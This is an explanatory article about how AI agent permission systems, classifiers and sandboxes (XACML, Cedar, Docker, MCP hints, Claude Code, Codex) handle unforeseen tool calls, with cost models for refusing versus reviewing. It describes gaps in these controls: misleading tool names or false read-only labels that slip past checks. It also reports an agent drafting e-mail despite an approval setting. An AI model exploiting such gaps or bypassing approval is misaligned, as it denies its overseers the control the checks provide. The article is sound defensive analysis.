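# What permission systems should do with actions their categories never anticipated

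## What is a permission system, and why will some actions fit none of its categories?

A permission system is the part of a computer system that decides, before an action runs, whether it may run. Phones and office networks have had them for decades. For example, an app cannot use a phone's camera until the owner agrees. In most of these systems, the designers define categories of action, such as "read a file" or "send data outside", and attach a rule to each. When an action comes up, the system looks for its category and applies the rule. Some actions fall into no category, and others fall into one whose designers had something else in mind, but the system still has to return an answer for them.

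AI agents make actions that fit no category more common. An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It acts through tool calls, each of which names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and supplies arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and tried out five commercial agents. They write that permissions are harder for agents than for ordinary software because agents behave nondeterministically, confuse instructions with data, and have "an arbitrary range of actions". Unlike an ordinary app, which has the functions its developers built in, an agent can combine tools in ways that nobody listed.

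### One tool call, from proposal to decision

For example, an office agent might look after files for an employee named Maria. Her company has set four rules for the agent. It may read files and write to them freely, but it must ask before deleting anything or sending anything to another person. Maria wants the agent to make her colleague Tom the owner of a shared budget folder.

Before changing the ownership, the agent proposes to read a spreadsheet in the folder, which is an easier case. In the terms used by *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), an enforcement point (here, software wrapped around the tool) holds the call and sends it to a policy decision point. The decision point checks the call against the organization's written rules and returns allow, deny or require approval. The spreadsheet call falls in the category "read", which the rules allow, so the tool runs. A deletion would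 have required approval, and Maria would have seen a prompt on her screen. Passing a decision to a person, or to a second, more careful reviewer, is called escalation.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a policy, puts the same decision as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments, Σ for the state of the running system and P for the policy in force. The formula does not include categories. They are a shortcut that lets one rule cover many combinations of tool, argument and state, but they can leave out the one input that matters in a particular case.

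Systems differ in who writes the policy. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts. A refused call goes back to the agent, which can correct itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the user sets the rules. When the agent first discovers a tool, a language model sorts it by its consequences, and the user's "allow", "ask" or "never" then applies to every later call to that tool.

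When no other rule decides whether an action is allowed, the system applies its default rule. A default-deny system refuses the action, and a default-allow system permits it.

### Four ways the categories can fail

Maria's four rules can fail to handle the change of owner in four ways, depending on how the company built the system and how the agent makes the call.

Suppose the agent calls a tool named "change owner", and the system, which sorts calls by tool name, finds no matching category. This is an unclassified action, and it is the easiest failure to notice because software can detect and log the empty result. Only the default rule can decide the case immediately, though someone may want to add a category later. In Yan's user study, 35 of the 113 participants set rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. Five of the 18 actions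 in the scripted day belonged to none of these categories and ran automatically. This caused no harm because all seven actions that overstepped the user's request happened to fall inside the four categories. A company can't arrange that in real use, as a researcher can when writing a script. Yan's working software prompts the user when a rule is missing, instead of running the action automatically as the study did.

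Now suppose the agent works through Google Drive. According to Google's *Transfer file ownership*, a guide for developers, a program changes a file's owner by creating or updating a permission on the file. A system that looks only at the general form of the call will probably classify this as "write", which Maria's company allows. But the effects are very different from those of an edit. Google tells users that the old owner becomes an editor, the new owner can then remove her, and she cannot cancel the transfer once he has accepted it. In a work account, the transfer does not need his acceptance. This is a misfiled action, meaning one that matches a category by its name or form but has effects that the people who wrote the category did not have in mind.

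A misfiled action triggers no warning. Because a rule matched it, the system never applies its default, so even the strictest default-deny would make no difference. The remedy is to examine what the particular call will do, starting with its arguments. In this case, the call must include a setting named transferOwnership, which Google's *Drive API . permissions* reference describes as required "as an acknowledgement of the side effect". Yan's classifier would miss this setting because it reads a tool's name, description and input format, not the arguments of an individual call.

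Yan also tested such a classifier on 100 tools it had not seen before. It agreed with human labelers on the main type of action 90% of the time, and on the full set of action labels 69% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The system let through 14% of what it should have blocked (the miss rate) and blocked 4% of what was permitted (the false-block rate). Asking the user whenever the classifier had low confidence lowered the miss rate only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%, so the classifier was confident in most of its misses. The test set was deliberately hard, which raises these error rates. But the human labelers worked from the same descriptions as the classifier and never ran the tools, so a tool with a misleading description could count as correctly labeled.

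Unclassified and misfiled actions together are unforeseen actions. Two further failures can look like them from outside and need different treatment.

Sometimes an action fits two categories whose rules conflict. Making Tom the owner changes a record, which is writing, and also hands material to another person, which is arguably sending. The rule for writing allows the call, but the rule for sending requires a prompt. The company foresaw both categories but didn't specify which takes precedence. Yan's software applies the strictest matching rule. *Agentao* arranges its rules in layers, with hard safety checks ahead of ordinary rules, so that a broad permission cannot override a narrow restriction meant for the task at hand. A theoretical argument for choosing the stricter rule goes back to Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper on programs that monitor other programs. Forbidding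 more actions never violates the kind of rule a monitor can enforce, but it does block legitimate work, and in the extreme case the monitor forbids everything.

The remaining failure is that the system lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule. Suppose the company does add a rule that the agent may change ownership only if the user asked. The system must then know whether Maria asked or the agent picked up the instruction from a comment that somebody left in a document. The scope of authorization is the set of actions and targets she has actually permitted, written down or not, and the system can't determine it from the tool call alone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives clearer examples, using an assistant that handles e-mail and payments. Enforcing a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient requires a running total and a trustworthy clock. Enforcing a rule that nothing goes out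 after the user revokes access requires a memory of the revocation. Enforcing a ban on e-mailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires judging what counts as personal information, and that judgment can be wrong.

New categories would not help with any of these. The system has to look something up, keep a history, or ask somebody who knows. It must also detect that a fact is missing, which current classifiers seem to do poorly. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the classifier ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. Yet only three of the full set of 120 tools scored below the confidence threshold that would have sent them to the user.

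### Why nobody can finish the list

New actions keep appearing, so adding "change ownership" and every other missing action to Maria's rules would not keep them complete. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) reports on a command-line program, for people and agents, that covers Drive, Gmail, Calendar and every other Google Workspace service. According to Google Workspace's *google-workspace-cli 0.22.5* documentation, the program has no fixed list of commands but builds them while running, from a directory that Google publishes. When Google adds an operation, the agent can use it without anybody in Maria's company installing anything. The same is largely true of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents find and call outside tools. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, cites a count of more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in a single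 store for that protocol.

The protocol lets toolmakers label their own tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four optional labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed environment. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four, which helps because every new tool then has a classification of sorts. But many toolmakers supply no labels, the programs that connect to the tools vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and a dishonest toolmaker can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Even an honest toolmaker could mark a transfer of ownership as non-destructive, because it erases nothing.

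General-purpose tools make the problem worse. A command shell runs any command it receives, so the category "run a command" covers both listing a folder and wiping a disk. Similarly, allowing the Workspace program as a whole allows everything from checking a calendar to giving away the budget folder.

Finer rules help up to a point. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan et al., 2026) proposes a file in which a website states what agents may do there, using rules that combine a verb, a target and a yes or no. A browser can mechanically enforce a ban on clicking the "Post" button, but not "do not impersonate an administrator", because no button or form corresponds to impersonation. The website writes such rules in ordinary language for the agent to interpret, and the format is open to verbs that nobody has thought of yet.

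If the company widens its categories until every action fits one, it will have misfiled actions instead of unclassified ones. For example, every action fits either "changes something" or "changes nothing", but this puts giving away a folder in the same category as correcting a typo.

Even a list of every tool and command would leave out the circumstances in which they are used. Whether searching a mailbox is safe depends on the session, as the protocol's maintainers point out. It becomes dangerous when the session combines private data, text from strangers and a way of sending messages out, because an attacker can plant an instruction in the text and receive the data. Shi and colleagues suggest scoring an action by the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing it and the reach of its effects, and taking the highest of the three. The same tool call would then score differently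 on an empty folder and a payroll folder. They also give an example of a harm that lies in no single action. A phone agent, reported in December 2025, had permission to simulate taps on the screen. It tapped at superhuman speed to grab tickets, and services including WeChat and Alipay froze the users' accounts.

People also disagree about what the rule should be. Michael and Roesner imagine a policy that blocks passport details from going to any website except a recognized airline's. This is too strict for a traveler who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who doesn't want the details sent anywhere. Lawyers call a related difficulty the open texture of general words.

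### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Shi and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that predefined permissions fail. Their theorem is that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions whatever input it receives. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. An agent could be instructed to simulate some program privately and to delete the system's files if, and only if, the simulation stops. Anyone who could certify this agent as safe or unsafe would also know whether the simulated program stops. No general method can determine that, so no general method can certify every agent.

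The result is sound, but it concerns certifying an agent in advance. A gate that checks each call doesn't have to predict what the same agent will do. The agent asks to delete the files only if the simulation stops, and the gate then refuses the request. Shi and colleagues conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors", which is a much stronger claim than their theorem supports.

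A quarter of a century earlier, Schneider had worked out which rules such a gate can enforce. A monitor that sees only a program's steps, and halts the program when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Access control rules have this form. Ray extends the analysis to agents whose tool calls cannot be undone, and concludes that a gate can enforce a "never" rule exactly when it can recognize a violation from the history and the facts available to it.

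The theorem matters more when the action is itself a program, as when an agent writes a script and asks to run it. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a gatekeeper can catch every breach of a prohibition by watching programs run, but that no finite, checkable rulebook can clear every safe program beforehand. To clear one of his example programs, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, because the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one.

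Ordinary programs are seldom this hard to check. Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Trial runs of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the group of longest programs, and trial runs of 128 steps or more missed none. He acknowledges that random programs are a poor stand-in for agents' scripts. A program written to defeat a particular checker can also always delay its violation until after the trial ends. A company can avoid this problem by running the script in a sandbox that checks each operation as the script attempts it.

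Shi and colleagues also argue against checking one step at a time because harm can build up over several steps. Their example, a harmless file listing that prepares the way for wiping the disk, is weak because the wipe is itself a step that the gate can block. A better example is reading a confidential file and then sending a message, since a company may permit each action alone. A monitor that keeps track of earlier steps can handle this, and the rule in Schneider's worked example forbids all sending once the program has read a file. However, that rule also blocks harmless messages. Whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the program would have sent had the secret been different, which a monitor cannot determine by watching a single run.

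All of these results take the line between permitted and forbidden as given. Shi and colleagues assume a fixed permission set, and Pérez-Acle assumes a norm that places every program on one side or the other. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) remarks that outside enforcement can keep a system safe only if its designers can specify the danger, and the same limit applies here. With Maria's folder, the company never decided whether the agent may change an owner, so even a gate that enforced the four written rules perfectly would need some other way to decide.

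## What do today's permission systems do with an action that no rule covers?

Suppose Maria's company connects her agent to a document service from a small supplier. The service has a tool called "hand_over" that gives a folder to another person. The supplier has not labeled the tool's effects, and none of the company's rules mentions the tool. Maria has asked the agent to make Tom the owner of the budget folder, so the agent proposes to call hand_over with the folder's name and Tom's address. Depending on the product and its settings, a permission system in use today would run the call, refuse it, ask Maria, or pass it to another language model for review.

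### Access-control languages

Designers of office and cloud software had to deal with missing rules long before there were AI agents. One result is XACML, a standard language for writing access rules, maintained by the standards body OASIS. The current edition, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), defines four possible results for a request. Besides Permit and Deny, there is NotApplicable, which means that no rule concerned the request, and Indeterminate, which means that the system could not finish evaluating the rules, for example because a rule depends on the user's department and the database that lists departments is down. A newer OASIS draft keeps the same four results.

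The call to hand_over would come back as NotApplicable. If the company had a rule allowing transfers only when the user asked for them, and the system had no record of what Maria asked for, the call would come back as Indeterminate.

The software around the tool still has to allow or refuse the action. XACML's "combining algorithms" merge the results of several rules into one, and a summary on an OASIS mailing list includes two that always return either Permit or Deny. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule permits the request and Deny otherwise, while permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule forbids the request and Permit otherwise.

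Both algorithms treat a missing rule and a missing fact the same way. This is most dangerous under permit-unless-deny. Suppose a rule forbids sending payroll data outside the company, and the system can't tell whether a file contains payroll data. The rule then doesn't produce a Deny, so the file goes out. Other algorithms can pass NotApplicable and Indeterminate on to the enforcement point. The standard defines one kind of enforcement point that refuses in both cases and another that permits in both, but it doesn't define what the basic kind does.

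Amazon's Identity and Access Management service (IAM) controls what people and programs may do in a customer's cloud account. It refuses any request that no policy allows, unless the request comes from the account's root user. An explicit denial overrides any number of permissions. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, follows the same logic with "permit" and "forbid" rules, so IAM and Cedar would both refuse hand_over.

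Even a system that refuses when no rule matches can be too permissive when a fact is missing. If a Cedar rule produces an error during evaluation, Cedar skips that rule and decides from the rest. Skipping a "permit" rule can only make the outcome stricter, but skipping a "forbid" rule can let through a request that another rule permits. Cedar's validator catches many such errors before the rules are used by checking them against a description of the expected data.

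### Docker's four safety modes

IAM and Cedar return a yes or no to a program, usually with no person waiting. Agent products can also ask the user. Docker's *Permissions* describes one such product, a program for running agents. The user writes patterns for calls to deny, allow or ask about, and the program checks them in that order.

If no pattern matches, the program labels the call. "Safe" covers shell commands on a fixed list, such as the one that lists a folder's contents, and tools whose makers marked them read-only. "Destructive" covers commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, and tools whose makers marked them destructive. Anything else is "unknown", which would include hand_over. The answer then depends on the session's safety mode:

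| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
| balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

In every mode, Docker treats an unknown call the same as a destructive one, so it could merge the two labels without changing any decision in the table. Docker intends "restricted" for unattended runs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt. By default, the program runs read-only tools and asks about everything else.

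The user may not have chosen the mode, though. Whoever writes an agent's configuration can set a default mode, including "autonomous", which applies if the user hasn't set one. Someone who downloads a ready-made agent and changes nothing could therefore end up with default-allow. Docker warns about this and advises users to read such configurations first or set their own mode.

The patterns can also let a misfiled action through. One of Docker's examples allows every tool whose name starts with "read_". If the supplier had called its tool "read_and_transfer", this pattern would have approved it, and the safety mode would never have applied. Docker says its permissions help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary against untrusted agents, for which it recommends a sandbox.

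### Labels that toolmakers supply

Docker's labels for outside tools rely on four optional labels that the Model Context Protocol added in March 2025 and calls annotations or hints. A missing label defaults to the worst case, which is false for readOnlyHint and idempotentHint (safe to repeat) and true for destructiveHint and openWorldHint (reaches outside systems). Under these defaults, hand_over counts as a tool that may do irreversible damage. So does an unlabeled tool that only searches a calendar, and its users will see prompts they don't need.

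The protocol's designers disagreed about whether the hints were worth having. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the original review how a client (the program that connects to the tools) could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The designers compromised by making every annotation a hint, telling clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it.

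Believing a hint that a tool is safe is riskier than believing a hint that it is dangerous. If a supplier wrongly marks a harmless tool as destructive, Maria gets an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly marks hand_over as read-only, she may get no prompt when she needs one. A client could accept warnings from any supplier, and accept reassuring hints only from suppliers the company has checked.

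The protocol's defaults have no effect unless a client applies them, and clients differ. In the open-source agent docs.rs' *ironclaw 0.24.0*, the function that checks annotations requires approval for a tool marked destructive but not for one with no annotations, which reverses the protocol's default. Another library on docs.rs follows the protocol and fills in missing hints with the worst-case values. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a program that sits between agents and tools and sorts calls into reading, writing and destructive ones. The program files an unlabeled tool under writing, which *Deep Dive* presents as following the protocol's pessimistic defaults. But under those defaults the tool would count as destructive, so an agent with permission to write but not to destroy could still call hand_over.

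### Claude Code: a model reviews the remainder

In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends tool calls that its rules don't decide to a second language model, called the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, are on a fixed list and run immediately, as do calls that match the user's own "allow" rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools like hand_over.

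The classifier follows written instructions to compare the call with a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. Many of the blocking rules describe effects, such as sending internal data outside or making a system harder to monitor, so they can cover tools that did not exist when Anthropic wrote them. The list in Anthropic's current documentation also includes a rule for deletions that no more specific deletion rule covers. It blocks deleting any data-holding resource unless the agent created it in the session or the user named it.

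When none of these rules describes an action, the classifier relies largely on the user's request. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Maria named both the folder and Tom, so the classifier would probably let hand_over run. If she had only asked the agent to tidy the folder, and the agent had decided that Tom should own it, the classifier should block the call.

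The classifier judges the hand_over call using only Maria's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. If the tool were named "process_item" instead, the classifier might be unable to tell that the call transfers ownership.

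The review has two stages. A quick check, instructed to lean toward blocking, clears most calls, and the classifier reasons at length only about the calls that the check flags. The agent receives a reason for each refusal and can look for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was present, Anthropic's original design ended the run at that point, but in the current version the agent keeps working without the refused action.

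Auto mode also keeps some actions from being misfiled under overly broad rules. Many users have a rule that allows every shell command, which would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier. Claude Code suspends such rules when auto mode starts and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

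Users can choose other modes. Manual mode asks the user about most changes, "dontAsk" refuses any action that would otherwise require asking the user, and "bypassPermissions" runs almost everything. Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now normally start in auto mode, unless the user or the organization has chosen otherwise.

### Codex: a boundary first, then a reviewer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies first on limiting what a command can reach. *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that, in the usual setup, lets commands change files only in the working folder and blocks network access. Codex can run an unlisted command inside the sandbox without asking, because the command can do only limited damage there. It needs approval to go outside the sandbox.

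OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* says that under the default policy, the model decides when to ask for approval. If the model doesn't ask, the sandbox still limits what the command can do.

The sandbox does not help with hand_over, because the tool runs on the supplier's computers and changes a folder stored there. Codex has separate controls for such tools, which depend on annotations. It always asks for approval to use a tool marked destructive, even if the supplier also marked it read-only. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting added in July that runs tools marked read-only and asks about all others, including unlabeled ones. It asks every time, so approving one transfer does not approve the next.

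Sources conflict on whether an older setting, "auto", requires approval for unlabeled tools. A change to the Codex code, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, shows that both before and after the change, Codex required approval only if the supplier had explicitly set certain hints. Under that code, hand_over would have run without approval. Vaughan's comparison of the settings also describes "auto" as running unlabeled tools, but Vaughan writes in the same article that Codex fills in missing hints with the protocol's defaults, which would make hand_over destructive and require approval. A company that uses "auto" should test what its own version does.

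Codex can also send approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says these include requests for network access that the sandbox blocked and for outside tools whose annotations require approval. The reviewing agent refuses critical-risk actions, requires sufficient user authorization for high-risk ones, and can allow lower-risk ones. OpenAI says it separates the roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Turning on auto-review once took three matching settings, but *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one flag has been enough since August.

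OpenAI's *Permissions* notes that auto-review does not widen the sandbox. Auto-review also does not check actions that the sandbox already allows. Claude Code's classifier covers more, because it reviews every shell command except those known to be harmless or covered by a user's rule. The Codex approach avoids many reviews but depends on the company drawing the sandbox boundary in the right place. For example, if Maria's only copy of the budget is in the working folder, a command that ruins it needs no approval.

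Products also differ in what they do when a reviewer fails to answer. Claude Code and Codex both block the action if their reviewer crashes or returns something unreadable. The coding agent from the data company Snowflake has a similar classifier, but if it fails, the user gets an ordinary prompt, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes another agent, which sends commands that aren't on its allowed list to an automatic reviewer. The reviewer refers them to a person only when it cannot safely approve them. Blocking suits unattended runs, but a prompt loses less work if somebody is there to answer it.

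### The same call in each system

These are the answers that Maria's request would get:

| System and setting | What happens to hand_over |
|---|---|
| XACML, deny-unless-permit | refused |
| XACML, permit-unless-deny | runs |
| IAM or Cedar | refused |
| Docker, strict or balanced | Maria decides |
| Docker, restricted | refused |
| Docker, autonomous | runs |
| IronClaw's annotation check | needs no approval |
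| MCPProxy | runs if the agent may use writing tools |
| Claude Code, Manual | Maria decides |
| Claude Code, auto | the classifier decides, and probably allows it |
| Codex, writes | Maria decides, or the reviewing agent if auto-review is on |

If the supplier had falsely marked hand_over as read-only, Docker's "balanced" and "restricted" modes and Codex's "writes" setting would all run it. Docker designed "restricted" to refuse whatever it doesn't recognize, but the false label would make it treat hand_over as a recognized tool.

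If the transfer had been the agent's idea and not Maria's, the fixed rules in the table would produce the same results, because they do not depend on her request. Only Maria or a reviewing model could check whether the call was within what she had authorized, and both make mistakes.

### Research proposals and commercial agents

Michael and Roesner found a wide gap between what researchers propose and what companies sell. They looked for three qualities in the 21 proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on a language model's judgment. Each quality appeared in 11 or 12 proposals, but no proposal had all three. Several had two, which they take as a sign that combining all three is technically possible.

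Even a system with all three could not apply a policy that nobody wrote. Five of the proposals take no explicit rules from the user and have a model predict the policy from the request and its context. This fills some gaps, but the model may predict wrongly. Michael and Roesner also found that no proposal had formally verified its enforcement code. They think verification would be worth the effort because agents produce inputs that nobody anticipated, and the enforcement code is a small part of the whole system.

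A wrong answer about an unforeseen action does more harm if the user cannot take it back. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others learn from the user's choices during a task but offer no way to prevent or undo that learning, so Maria's approval of one transfer to Tom could become a standing permission.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT, the last in both its chat and agent modes. They set up fresh accounts, granted a few permissions, and gave each agent tasks under every available setting. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to a model that the user could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its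 agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.

The Claude chatbot created an e-mail draft without asking, even though the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July. They attribute it to a hidden model reviewer, partly because Claude, when asked, said that it had inferred permission from their prompt. But a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, and a fixed exemption for drafts could have produced the same log entry.

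Some of these products have changed since the tests. A September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes permission settings for each connected account, so a user can now set different permissions for a work mailbox and a private one.

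## Should the default be to refuse or to allow?

For half a century, the standard answer in computer security has been to refuse. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. One of its eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", amounts to default-deny. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Saltzer (1974) had already made nearly the same argument in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, which describes the security of a shared computer system at MIT.

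In a large system, the designers will not have thought carefully about every object. The objects they neglected stay closed if access requires a rule, and open if refusal does. A mistake in a default-deny system usually shows up as a wrong refusal, which somebody notices quickly and can fix by changing the rule. A mistake in a default-allow system lets in somebody who should have stayed out, and it can go unnoticed because nothing stops working.

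For example, if Maria's company refuses hand_over by default, she finds out the same day that her agent could not transfer the folder, and she can ask for a rule. If the company allows it by default, the tool works from the start, but the company may not learn that its agents can give folders away until one gives away the wrong one.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still includes fail-safe defaults among the 1975 principles that apply to AI agents. But the argument that mistaken refusals get noticed is weaker for agents, because a refusal goes back to the agent and not to a person who might complain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which the reviewing agent refused seven. In four cases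 Codex carried on by a safer route, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Carrying on is good for the task, but if the refusal was a mistake, nobody may ever find out. A company that relies on refusals to reveal its missing rules therefore has to log each refusal and have somebody read the log.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Multics made an exception by letting a file's owner open it to a whole project and then exclude one member by name. Saltzer admitted in a footnote that this broke the principle of refusing by default, and explained that the alternative was to list every other member of the project.

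### What each choice costs

How much protection refusing buys, and at what price, depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. A simple model makes this precise. For an unforeseen action that reaches the default rule, let

- p be the chance that the action is harmful,
- H be the harm it does if it is harmful and runs,
- B be the value lost if it is harmless and the system blocks it,
- c be the cost of a review,
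- m be the reviewer's miss rate, and
- f be the reviewer's false-block rate.

The expected costs are then:

- Allow: pH
- Refuse: (1 − p)B
- Review: c + pmH + (1 − p)fB

The company pays c for every review. It also suffers the harm when the reviewer misses a harmful action, and loses the value when the reviewer blocks a harmless one.

Refusing is cheaper than allowing when (1 − p)B < pH. Adding pB to both sides gives B < p(B + H), so refusing is cheaper when

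p > B/(B + H).

If a harmful action does 100 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, refusing does less expected damage once the chance of harm exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. At 20 times the damage, the threshold is 4.8%, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. Defenders of default-allow therefore have to show both that almost all unforeseen actions are harmless and that the rare harmful one does limited damage.

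The option of declining to decide comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow analyzed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A classifier with a "reject option" can pass a case on instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes Chow's rule, which is to reject whenever the expected penalty for guessing exceeds the penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0.2 for a rejection, the classifier should guess only when one answer is more than 80% likely. For a permission system, the two guesses are "harmless, so allow" and "harmful, so refuse", and rejection means sending the action for review.

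This version of the rule gives both kinds of wrong guess the same penalty and ignores mistakes by whoever receives the rejected case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) drop both assumptions in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, which studies a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Their main scenario assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review, and the expert can also be wrong. The review formula above has the same structure as theirs but uses separate rates for the reviewer's two kinds of error.

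### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of unforeseen actions are harmful, and measure everything in units of the value lost by blocking a harmless one, so B = 1. A review costs 0.05, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. One reviewer misses 86% of harmful actions and another misses 11%. With the second reviewer and H = 100, for example, review costs 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.11 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.004 × 1, or about 0.16. The full results are:

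| Choice | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.20 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Refuse | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Review, m = 86% | 0.23 | 0.91 | 8.65 |
| Review, m = 11% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.15 |

If only the 86% reviewer is available, the best choice is to allow at H = 20, review at H = 100 and refuse at H = 1,000. With the 11% reviewer, review is best at 20 and 100, but refusal is still best at 1,000. A better reviewer is worth consulting over a much wider range of H. The range is between about 39 and 109 for the 86% reviewer, and between about 6 and 851 for the 11% reviewer.

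When the stakes are highest, it makes sense to refuse without asking even a good reviewer, because the company would have to refuse whatever the reviewer said. Of the actions that the 11% reviewer approves, about one in 900 is still harmful. At a harm of 1,000, an approved action does 1.11 of harm on average, which is more than the action is worth.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that act on stored information, such as an old shipping address. As the harm from a mistake grows, the best choice changes from proceeding to checking first, and then to declining without a check. If checking is too burdensome, the best choice goes straight from proceeding to declining. If the check is perfect and not too burdensome, it stays worthwhile however high the stakes. Doctors use similar reasoning about tests. *Rational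 use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* advises against a further tuberculosis test when even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat.

### How far to trust the inputs

All of these inputs are illustrative. The miss rates are close to those that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives for paid human testers and for the company's classifier. Anthropic measured the false-block rate for an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, and the example applies that rate to both reviewers for simplicity. The example also uses the same c for both, which favors the human reviewer, since c is usually higher for interrupting a person than for running a model.

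There is some support for a p of about 1%. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer refused seven of them, or about 1%. But not all of the 720 were unforeseen, and the reviewer could have missed some harmful ones. Some of the seven refusals could have been mistakes, since a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce about three wrong refusals in 720 reviews. p would also be higher if an agent went looking for actions that no rule covers.

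A wrong estimate of p can lead a company to choose a very different default. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a system that scores each request for risk and refuses those above a threshold. At the strictest threshold, the system stopped 99.91% of attacks but refused 89.91% of legitimate requests. At the loosest, it stopped 73.65% of attacks and refused 3.60% of legitimate requests. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and refused 77 more legitimate requests. According to the paper, an operator should choose a threshold below 75 if one successful attack does more than about 0.84 times as much harm as one wrong refusal.

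That ratio depends on the mix of requests in the test. The percentages and counts imply about two attacks for every legitimate request, far more than in ordinary office work. If only 1% of requests were attacks, and the two rates changed by the same amounts, the stricter setting would cause about 163 wrong refusals for each extra attack it stopped. An operator who relied on the 0.84 figure in an office like Maria's would refuse far too many requests.

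A deeper problem is that a new kind of action may have no past cases from which to estimate p. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline: ambiguity, where a case could belong to more than one known class, and novelty, where it is unlike the cases in the training data. The call to hand_over may be novel in this sense, and a classifier that reports 99% confidence about such a case may be right less often than that.

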